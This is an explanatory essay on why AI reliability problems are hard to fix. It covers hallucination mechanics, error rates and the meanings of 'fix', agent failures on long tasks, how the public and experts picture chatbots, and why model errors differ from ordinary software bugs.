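# Why practitioners underestimate how hard AI reliability problems are to fix

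## Reliability, errors and what counts as fixing them

AI reliability is how consistently and predictably an artificial intelligence system performs correctly across repeated and varied uses. Much of the current debate concerns language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These models now answer customers, draft legal documents and write software. They also produce plausible statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. The best-documented kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court case or article that does not exist.

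People often claim that practitioners underestimate how hard these errors are to fix. "Practitioners" can include the lawyer or nurse who uses a chatbot at work, the manager who buys a system for a department, the engineer who builds it and the official who writes rules for it. Which of these people the claim is true of, if any, depends partly on what they believe and partly on what "error", "reliable" and "fix" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

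### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to give the actual next token a higher probability. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation of how language continues in a given context, rather than a table of stored replies. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting the same weights using example answers and human ratings of answers. After that, the weights stay frozen. A user who corrects a chatbot changes the text the model is working from in that conversation, but not the weights.

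To produce an answer, the model takes in the text so far (the product's built-in instructions, the conversation and any documents the product has fetched) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. This process includes looking up facts only if the product's builders added a step for it. Many have, which is why Lin warns against dismissing these products as "just autocomplete". One model with access to genomics databases scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. An error rate therefore applies to a whole product in a particular set-up, not to the model alone.

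Language models produce false statements by the same process as true ones, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely misspells words, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday appeared once in the training text, or never, the model still assigns probabilities to dates, and the software still picks one. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and requested a date only if the answer was known, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

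Their mathematical argument turns this into a lower bound. Imagine a test made half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model as a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least

2 × (its misclassification rate on that test) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ.

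A language model has to generate errors where it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true. This holds when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. It also requires one kind of match between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, which pretraining itself pushes the model towards. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

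Fabricated citations fit this account well. A legal citation follows a pattern (two party names, a volume, a court, a year) that models reproduce fluently. But which combinations correspond to real cases is largely arbitrary, like people's birthdays, so a model can't work it out from the pattern.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would also be of little use to most people. Declining to answer, which researchers call abstention, always avoids a false statement but leaves the question unanswered. Models often guess instead, and this has a lot to do with how developers train and grade them.

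### Error rate and reliability

An error rate is the share of outputs of a stated kind that are wrong under stated conditions. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, accuracy figures should always come with a clearly defined test set that represents the expected use. Without that information, a reader can't tell which outputs or conditions a vendor's "95% accurate" covers.

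Reliability is different from accuracy. NIST, following an international standard, defines it as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. Suppose two systems each answer 95% of tax questions correctly. System A always fails on the same 5%, all of them about foreign pensions, while System B has a one-in-twenty chance of failing on any question.

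Once someone notices that System A gets foreign pension questions wrong, staff can answer those questions themselves. No such rule helps with System B, but asking it three times and taking the majority answer raises accuracy from 95% to about 99.3%. Repeating the question doesn't help with System A, which will give the same wrong answer three times.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide a way to measure this distinction for agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions with software tools. They score reliability on four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and severity of failure. For consistency of outcome, they take the share p of successful runs on each task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. System A scores a perfect 1, because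 p is always 0 or 1, while System B scores 0.9², or 0.81, even though their error rates are identical.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, five times on each task. They set the randomness control to zero wherever a model offered one, and outcomes still varied between runs. Overall reliability improved only a little over the period, while accuracy improved a lot. They used two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and the more structured benchmark, a customer service simulation, showed the larger gains.

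Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested 19 models at the software company Postman on completing chains of requests to web services. When one success in five attempts was enough, the models scored between 85% and 92%. When all five attempts had to succeed, they scored between 42% and 86%. The strongest models' all-five scores were only two to four points below their average scores, so on well-defined tasks inconsistency is largely a weakness of smaller models. I would not expect that to hold for open-ended work, where Rabanser and colleagues found barely any improvement.

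### Three senses of "fix"

Suppose an online shoe shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its chatbot sometimes says 60 days. The chatbot gets 1,000 refund questions a week and answers 5% of them wrongly, so it gives 50 customers a week the wrong return period. The manager asks for a fix, which could mean repair, reduction or containment.

Fixing the error means making it impossible. The shop could add a "returns" button to the chat window that displays a paragraph written by staff, which will never give the figure as 60 unless a person types 60. But some customers will ignore the button and type "these pinch, can I send them back?", and the error can still occur as long as the language model writes the reply. To rule it out, the shop has to stop the model from answering anything about returns, including questions nobody thought to list. The shop then loses some of the flexibility that made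 a language model attractive.

Reduction means the error occurs less often. The shop adds the policy to the chatbot's instructions or moves to a better model, and the rate drops from 5% to 0.5%. Five customers a week, or about 260 a year, now get the wrong answer, and the shop does not know which ones. For a shoe shop this may be acceptable.

Containment means that the error still occurs but something catches it before it does harm. The shop could add a small program that scans each reply for a number of days and blocks any reply where the number is not 30. If the scanner catches nine wrong replies in ten, 5 of the original 50 get through. With reduction as well, one gets through every two weeks. That assumes the scanner is as good at catching the leftover errors as the common ones, which it may not be, because a reply like "you have until the end of next month" contains no number to scan.

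In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. No safeguard contained the error, and the tribunal held the airline liable, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot could itself be responsible.

Reliability engineers use "repair" more loosely. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count retraining a model, revising a policy and tightening a control as repairs, though most such changes only make an error rarer or easier to catch. This usage is respectable in engineering, but it can mislead a buyer who takes "repaired" to mean the error is gone. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and abstains or passes the question to a person. The shoe shop's customer, who wanted an answer, may not consider that a success.

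Any of these fixes can stop working. Pan and colleagues stress that test results hold only for the configuration that produced them, so changing the model, instructions or documents requires new tests. A shop that measured 0.5% in March and switched models in June can't assume that figure still holds. The new model may handle refunds better but start misstating delivery times, a kind of failure engineers call a regression.

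### Extra nines and long tasks

Engineers often count reliability in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Out of 10,000 answers, a 90% system gets 1,000 wrong, a 99% system 100 and a 99.9% system 10. Each extra nine removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, even though the gain in percentage points shrinks from nine to less than one.

Each tenfold reduction in a system's failure rate takes about ten times as many trials to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than one time in ten, a tester needs about 30 trials in a row without a failure. For one in a hundred the number is about 300, and for one in a thousand about 3,000. A practitioner who has tried a chatbot fifty times and seen no mistakes therefore has little evidence that it fails less than one time in a thousand.

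Additional nines of reliability matter most when a task has many steps. If each of N steps succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^N.

| Success per step | 20 steps all succeed | 100 steps all succeed | Steps at which the chance drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

A system with a 99% success rate per step fails about two times in three over 100 steps, even though 99% sounds excellent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out a more encouraging pattern in the table: each extra nine of per-step reliability makes the feasible task roughly ten times longer, so small gains can have large effects.

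The formula assumes that every step is necessary, that failures on different steps are unrelated, and that nobody recovers from a mistake. Real agents break all of these assumptions. In tests by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, from which the formula predicts about 35% success on 20-step chains. Its actual success rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the test did not grade every intermediate step. The rest is probably because a model that copes with the early part of a job tends to cope with the later part too. Success still fell with length, from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on 20-step chains across all 19 models, even after Wan and colleagues excluded the chains that no model could pass.

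Researchers have not settled whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that it stays constant, like radioactive decay. He withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao objects that the data cannot show this. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the hard ones fail early and the survivors are mostly easy, so the risk appears to fall even when it is constant within each task. In Zhao's experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. Ord notes that two curves fit the existing data about equally well but give maximum task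 lengths that differ by a factor of 20 when a task has to succeed 99% of the time.

An agent's ability to recover from errors may matter more than its error rate per step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a worked model with illustrative numbers, in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of making the task fail. With no recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of noticing and undoing the error, about 60% do. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to annotate 95 failed real runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often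 agents recover.

Other researchers try to lower the error rate of each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) starts from the idea that splitting work into the smallest possible pieces does this, which helps where the work splits cleanly. The multiplication formula is best treated as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", in the words of *The Horizon Gap* (2026). It shows why a good score on short questions does not guarantee a good score on long jobs, but it should not be used as a forecast.

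### The claim in three premises

The claim that practitioners underestimate the difficulty bundles together three premises:

1. AI errors are hard to remove.
2. Practitioners think that they are easy to remove.
3. That belief changes what practitioners do.

How hard errors are to fix depends on what counts as fixing them. Eliminating them is hard wherever a language model composes the answer freely. Reducing their number can be quick, and some errors have become much rarer. Preventing harm from the errors that remain depends on whether someone can easily check the output. A refund period is easy to check, but a medical judgement is hard. Someone who expects a problem to be fixed may be quite right if they mean that it will become rarer.

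Practitioners' views on how easy reliability problems are to fix probably vary with their role. The belief in easy fixes looks weak among people who build agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams, surveyed 306 practitioners and found that reliability was the top development challenge. In 68% of the deployed systems they studied, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. People who thought errors were easy to remove would be unlikely to build that way. But the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and teams that had deployed a system, and it provides little evidence about the customers who buy such systems or the staff who use them.

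The link from belief to behaviour also needs its own evidence. A lawyer may expect next year's model to be flawless and still check every citation today. Another may know that chatbots fabricate cases but skip the check because a filing is due. Both this lawyer and one who doesn't know about the fabrication can overrely on AI, which means accepting a wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught. Better information about AI would help only the one who didn't know. Practitioners can also be too pessimistic. Someone who thinks the errors are permanent may reject a tool that now has a lower error rate than the people it would assist.

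## What people believe happens when AI gets something wrong

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, used to predict what the system will do and when it will fail. The picture can be wrong and still lead to good predictions. Suppose a paralegal believes that a chatbot looks up answers in a large database. She asks it for the capital of Australia, the boiling point of ethanol and the author of *Middlemarch*, and gets three correct answers, just as she would from a database. Then she asks for a court decision about a landlord who refused to allow a guide dog. A database would return a real case or no result. A language model can also return a case that doesn't exist, with a plausible name and year, and her earlier questions gave her no reason to expect that.

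A user who wrongly thinks of an AI as a database also misunderstands how to fix its errors. Someone can find and correct a bad record in a database, so she might report a false case to the company and assume that this settles the matter.

### Four pictures of a chatbot

Four ideas about how chatbots work recur in research on how people understand them. For each, the table shows what a wrong answer would be if that idea were accurate, and what would fix it.

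| Picture | What a wrong answer would be | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine or database | A bad or missing record, or a badly worded search | Correct or add the record, or search again |
| Program with written rules | A faulty or missing rule | A programmer rewrites the rule |
| Human-like colleague | Ignorance, carelessness or dishonesty | Explain the mistake, or train or discipline the colleague |
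| Text predictor | A likely continuation that happens to be false | No single correction; change the training, add tools or check the output |

A bad database record, a faulty rule and a colleague's misunderstanding usually stay fixed once someone corrects them. People who think of a chatbot as a database, a set of rules or a colleague therefore have reason to expect its errors to be easy to fix.

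Each of these pictures is partly true. Many products do search the web, and builders do write instructions and filters around the model. Telling a chatbot about a mistake often improves its next reply, much as it would with a colleague, though the improvement usually ends with the conversation. People also mix the pictures. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study that collected metaphors for AI from the public, one person described it as "if google pretended to be a human". Of the metaphors collected, 10% compared AI to a brain and 9% to a search engine.

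How companies present a chatbot affects how people picture it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that short videos portraying chatbots as companions, tools or machines could shift people's beliefs about the chatbots' mental capacities and, to some extent, how much people relied on them. Experience also affects how people interpret errors. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), earlier research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people who had a computing background or used chatbots heavily treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices found it uncanny and took it as something the chatbot had chosen to do.

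The view of AI as a text predictor comes closest to the actual mechanism, but it gives little help in predicting when errors will occur. It implies that some plausible answers will be false, but people can't tell from it which ones.

### What Americans told pollsters

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They published the full dataset and an analysis that focused on attitudes to AI. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post by an education researcher, analyses the questions about how chatbots work.

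The pollsters asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Of the respondents, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% that it guesses which words should come next, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes the answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. This is understandable, because a correct answer looks the same to the user whether the software looked it up or predicted it.

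Many people also think chatbots are rule-based. Asked how chatbots learn to write, a third of respondents said that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 39% chose the most accurate option, that the system read huge amounts of text.

These figures probably overstate the confusion a little. The four answers about how a chatbot responds to a question account for all respondents, so the pollsters apparently offered no "don't know" option. By August 2025 some chatbots could search the web, and a person who had seen one do so might reasonably choose the option closest to a search. The blog post suggests that picturing chatbots as databases leads people to trust them too much, but gives no figures to show this.

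The poll also asked what "hallucination" means in AI, and 51% answered correctly. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. People can know about the errors without knowing the word, so this result doesn't support the blog post's conclusion that the other half of the public doesn't know that AI makes things up. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of these adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority said that it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. Only 11% found its results very trustworthy.

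Most Americans already expect AI to make errors, and it is more common to misunderstand where those errors come from. Kelley and colleagues also found that trust in AI results was much more strongly associated with finding AI useful than with being familiar with it. People who thought AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results as people who thought it not useful. People very familiar with AI had 2.3 times the odds of those who were not. The survey can't show which came first, since people may find AI useful because they trust it.

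### How users explain a bad answer

Interviews show in more detail how these beliefs work in practice. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students at King's College London use Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot built into a web browser. They asked the students to think aloud while researching the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planning a day out.

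Most commonly, students thought of Copilot as a search engine that searched the web for their question and summarised the results. This was close to the truth, because Copilot did ground its answers in web searches. But randomness in word choice can change the answer to the same question even when the sources have not changed, and many students believed the answer would stay the same.

When Copilot gave an unhelpful answer, students often blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. Wording does affect the answer, so that explanation is sometimes right. But someone who blames every failure on the prompt will never conclude that the product itself has an error rate.

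The students trusted Copilot's links on matters of fact, mostly without opening them. One asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and got an answer with a link that seemed to lead to a health service website. When the interviewer prompted a closer look, the student found that the page was about structuring conversations with people in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The student had judged the answer correct because it sounded logical, and began to doubt it only after seeing the page. The participants were mostly young women at one university, all with some experience of conversational AI, so the study shows how thinking of AI as a search engine can mislead people, but not how often it does.

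Similar assumptions appear in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who used chatbots to find sexual and reproductive health information. Many participants were unsure how the chatbots produced answers, and many assumed the chatbots searched databases or rephrased online sources.

Technical training doesn't reliably remove the idea that a model works like a database. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) used open questions to ask 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university what hallucinations they had seen, how they recognised them, and why models hallucinate. Most of the 52 who answered the question about causes pointed to the way models generate text, which is broadly right, and over 40% of the comments on that theme mentioned statistical prediction.

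Others thought the model looks up answers in a store of data and invents something when it can't find the entry. Twenty comments blamed the training data, half of them because it had gaps. Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that this can lead people to assume complete data would end hallucination. It would not, because models can also misstate birthdays that appear in their training text. One student suspected faulty code, which is close to seeing an AI error as an ordinary software bug, and several blamed unclear prompts or very long conversations. Each explanation suggests a different fix, such as adding the missing entry, correcting the code or rewriting the prompt.

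Shoufan and Esmaeil sorted 96 comments about how students recognise hallucinations. Slightly more than half described judging the answer by feel, for being illogical, too long or without sources. The other 46% described checking it. Of these, 70% used something outside the model, such as lecture slides or running the code. The other 30% used the same model, for instance by asking the question again to see whether the answer changed, which can reveal only errors that vary between attempts.

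A sample this small, from one programme at one university, can show that misconceptions survive technical training but not how common they are. The percentages count comments rather than students, so one student could contribute several. The students also answered online under their own names and could look things up first, so their explanations may be better than what they would say unprepared. Nearly a quarter of the comments about kinds of hallucination concerned wrong or invented sources, but Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that students reported these because they are easy to check, and that subtler errors go unnoticed.

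Better teaching might help, but the results so far are mixed. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which people who used an interactive diagram of a language model answered conceptual questions about it more accurately than people who read articles or watched videos. Another experiment used interactive pages to teach people about four topics. Understanding improved for three, but scores on language models fell, even among people who had no tutorial. Lincroft and colleagues tested their own teaching tool against the interactive diagram with 61 non-experts and could not tell which taught people more.

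### Experts and their slogans

Researchers and policymakers also rely on what Lin calls folk theories, the simplified, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act. "Folk" describes the kind of explanation, so an expert can hold a folk theory and a technical account at the same time. Some folk theories began as careful arguments. For example, "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a wide critique of large models, and it became a folk theory when people repeated it as a full description of how the models work.

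Lin identifies six misconceptions, each with some truth in it.

| Misconception | What it gets right | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Pretraining does teach them to predict the next token | Later training and tools change what the product can do |
| They give the average of the internet | Pretraining favours common patterns in text | Bland answers mostly reflect product settings, such as low randomness |
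| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | Products can store information separately and add it to later conversations |
| Fine-tuning is a removable safety filter | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
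| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without human-like minds | Skill at a task is no proof of beliefs or intentions, and lacking a human mind is no proof of incompetence |

The misconceptions about memory and fine-tuning most directly affect what people expect from fixes. Someone who thinks a chatbot learns from its conversations may correct it once, read its apology and expect the error not to return. An official who thinks of fine-tuning as a filter may assume that a developer can add a correction without changing anything else. But fine-tuning can cause regressions. For example, correcting a model's medical advice might also make it refuse harmless questions about cooking.

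Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose official app refuses or deflects politically sensitive questions. Some of the censorship comes from filters on the company's servers and some from the model's weights, so running the model without the filters doesn't remove all of it. Outside groups have removed much of the rest by retraining or editing the weights, and they report that the model kept most of its other abilities. So it is sometimes possible to change one behaviour without damaging the others, but it takes retraining or editing the weights and then testing everything else.

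Dismissive slogans such as "just autocomplete" encourage too much pessimism instead. Lin cites PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, as a counterexample. On questions about the literature, 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

Folk theories also appear in official guidance. Lin quotes the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which both warn authors that a model may give an incomplete picture because its training text ends at a certain date. That depends on the product, since many can look up current sources. An author who reads this warning might expect a newer model to solve the problem and skip comparing the claim with its source, which is the check that matters. Lin makes a conceptual argument with examples and doesn't measure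 how many researchers or officials hold each misconception.

### Guessing where the next error will be

People who misunderstand how a chatbot works could still learn from experience when to distrust it, as they often do with colleagues. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that this is much harder to learn with AI.

Schneier and Sanders point out that human mistakes tend to cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say "I don't know" when asked about calculus. People also make more mistakes when they are tired. Society has built safeguards around such patterns, such as rotating casino dealers before they lose concentration. Schneier and Sanders think language models make errors at seemingly random points across all subjects, and state them as confidently as correct answers. A model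 that correctly explains what makes a product profitable might still get wrong what money is. If so, a manager can't test a few of the model's skills, find the weak area and supervise that, as she would with a new employee.

AI errors cluster on facts that are rare in the training text, such as some birthdays, but users can't easily tell which facts those are. A model may know one minor poet's birthday and invent another's, though both questions look equally hard. Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors don't cluster is too strong, and they offer no data for it.

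*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea, in which an AI is reliable near the points its knowledge covers and less reliable in the gaps between them. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9, the average gap is 5 units wide. But nine in ten questions land in the wider gap, so the average question falls in a gap 8.2 units wide. Users therefore meet more error than the average gap suggests. In this model, expanding the AI's knowledge improves its average reliability but leaves some chance of large errors.

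In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing an AI's answer to one question changes people's expectations of its answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

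For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how an AI answered one didn't change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, gave them no reason to expect correct arithmetic. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict people's reactions gave a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one.

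They then used the program to compare eight language models, scoring how well each model's actual answers matched what people would expect of it. When mistakes and missed opportunities counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest, at 0.569. When mistakes were weighted so heavily that a person should rely on the model only if at least 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, slightly below Alpaca, a far smaller model, at 0.392. Larger models answer more questions well, so people become more confident in them, even on questions they get wrong.

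Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both will probably use the first only for arithmetic, which it always gets right, but may decide that the second is good at all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal amounts of work in the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong, so the more capable model gives worse results.

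This research is limited because participants saw only one answer before revising, the models are now old, and the comparison between models relies on predicted human reactions. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) comes closest to a follow-up, though it did not repeat the experiment. It suggests that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success had no relation to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder, although they relied on human difficulty about half as much as when predicting another person's performance.

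In another of their experiments, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to ChatGPT, and learned each time whether it was solved. Humans were better at the easy problems and ChatGPT at the hard ones, so the best policy was to use each where it was stronger. Even after 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose ChatGPT for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". There were fewer than 60 people in each group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

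The same habit can also make people too harsh. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by a real parenting chatbot that answered most questions well. Some parents saw an answer to a related question, such as where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw an equally useless answer on a more distant subject, such as baby food. Of those who saw the more distant answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the related ones.

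In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had expected bids to depend on whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams, but they found no significant difference. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more.

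The number of errors also had little effect on the bids. A person who took the demonstration at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and up to 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their own skill rather than the tool.

These findings suggest how people may misjudge a fix. ChatGPT was once notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Someone who sees a new version count correctly may conclude that it has become more careful in general, and so is less likely to invent a court case. But counting letters and recalling cases are different problems, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

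### Professionals, and a question surveys seldom ask

Professionals misjudge AI too, although the evidence mostly concerns their behaviour rather than their beliefs. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In a 2025 survey that Kelley and colleagues summarise, knowledge workers said they checked AI output against other sources, but that lack of time limited how critically they could think. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which even machine learning practitioners placed too much trust in software meant to explain a model's predictions. These findings don't show whether the professionals thought AI errors would be easy to remove.

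Hardly any surveys directly ask people what they believe happens when AI gets something wrong. Kelley and colleagues set out to learn whether people think AI makes mistakes, what kinds it makes, whether people check for them, and which warnings they find useful. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey that asked chatbot users how accurate they found the answers, how often they had received false ones in the past 30 days, and how they checked. Responses to these questions can show that people expect errors, but not whether they expect the errors to go away.

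A more direct question might be, "If a chatbot invented a court case today, could its maker make sure it never invented another? How long would that take?" A separate question would have to ask whether the maker could make such inventions rarer.

Without such questions, researchers have to infer whether people believe AI errors are easy to fix from how they think AI works, and the inference can be wrong in either direction. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database may also think that nobody will ever clean up the database, while someone who knows that it predicts words may be sure that next year's version will predict them perfectly. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students wrote that hallucination "is unavoidable until now". The student accepted that errors happen today but left open whether they will last.

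## The belief that an AI error is a bug that can be found and removed

Most people have learned from experience that when an app crashes and customers complain, the maker releases an update and the crashes stop. A lawyer who expects the same fix for a chatbot that invents court cases is applying a sensible lesson to a program that works differently.

The belief that an AI error is a bug that can be found and removed depends on five assumptions: errors are in the code, reading the code will reveal them, a fixed error stays fixed, the same input always gives the same output, and a team can build a program that meets a written specification. These are roughly true of ordinary software, but each fails to some degree for a trained model.

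### Five assumptions from ordinary software

The shoe shop's checkout should give free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but customers who spend exactly £50 have to pay for delivery. A programmer opens the code, finds that another person wrote a line testing whether the total is greater than 50, and changes the test to "greater than or equal to".

No single line of code makes the shop's chatbot sometimes give the return period as 60 days instead of 30. The code that runs a language model does arithmetic and picks tokens, and it can do both perfectly while the reply is wrong. The wrong figure comes from the weights, which developers set by training on trillions of words. Perhaps many shops in that text offered 60 days, but no single document caused the error. *AI Is Not Software*, an essay from 2024, compares this with a disappointing photograph, for which people blame the photographer and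 not the camera's software. One reader replied that camera software does sometimes ruin a picture. Chatbots can also fail because of their code, for instance when a connection times out, and programmers fix those errors as they would any other bug.

Reading a model is also less useful than reading code. Code has names and comments that explain what each part does. A model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can point to the one that means "60 days". The training text is readable but far too long to read in full, and the effect of any one passage depends on all the others. Engineers usually guess the cause, add or remove training examples, and check whether the error becomes rarer.

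Once the programmer has corrected the checkout, an order of £50 gets free delivery every time until someone changes that code again. Programmers often add a regression test, a small automatic check that runs on every new version, to catch any change that brings the error back. If the shop's developer trains the chatbot on corrected answers about returns, it may then answer "What is your returns policy?" correctly but still tell a customer who writes "I've had these six weeks and they pinch" to send the shoes back. The developer knows only that the error did not appear in the questions she tried.

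To find a bug, a programmer usually starts by making it happen again. If a chatbot gets 5% of refund questions wrong at random, an engineer who repeats a customer's question will probably see the right answer. She would have to ask it 14 times to have a better than even chance of seeing the mistake once. Rabanser and colleagues saw outcomes vary even with the randomness setting turned off. Small changes in wording, such as a missing question mark, can also change the answer.

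A programmer can turn the free delivery rule into code and test it at £49.99 and £50. A developer can't write "never invent a court case" into a model's weights. She can only train the model on examples and ratings that favour real cases, and hope that the pattern carries over to questions outside the training set. Narrow specifications are easier to enforce. For example, the software that picks tokens can rule out any that would break a required format, so that a reply always contains a valid date, but it can't ensure that the date is right.

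### What developers change instead

Without a faulty line to correct, developers have several other ways to change what a product does.

| Method | What the developer changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All the weights, by training again on different text | Any behaviour may change, so old test results no longer apply |
| Fine-tuning | The existing weights, using examples or ratings | Behaviour that the examples never covered may change |
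| Standing instructions | Text that the model processes before every conversation | The model may not follow them, or may apply them too widely |
| Filter | A separate program that screens questions or replies | It blocks good replies that resemble bad ones, and misses unusual wordings |
| Fact editing | A small set of weights linked to one fact | Related facts may no longer agree with the edited one |
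| Rollback | The whole version, by restoring an earlier one | Improvements disappear, and older errors come back |

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a new model, but it changes the weights used for every reply, so it can cause new failures even when the average score improves. Suppose the old version of a chatbot got 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong. The update may have corrected 35 answers and broken 15 that were right. A customer whose work depends on one of those 15 now has a worse product, and the developer won't notice unless she compares the two versions question by question.

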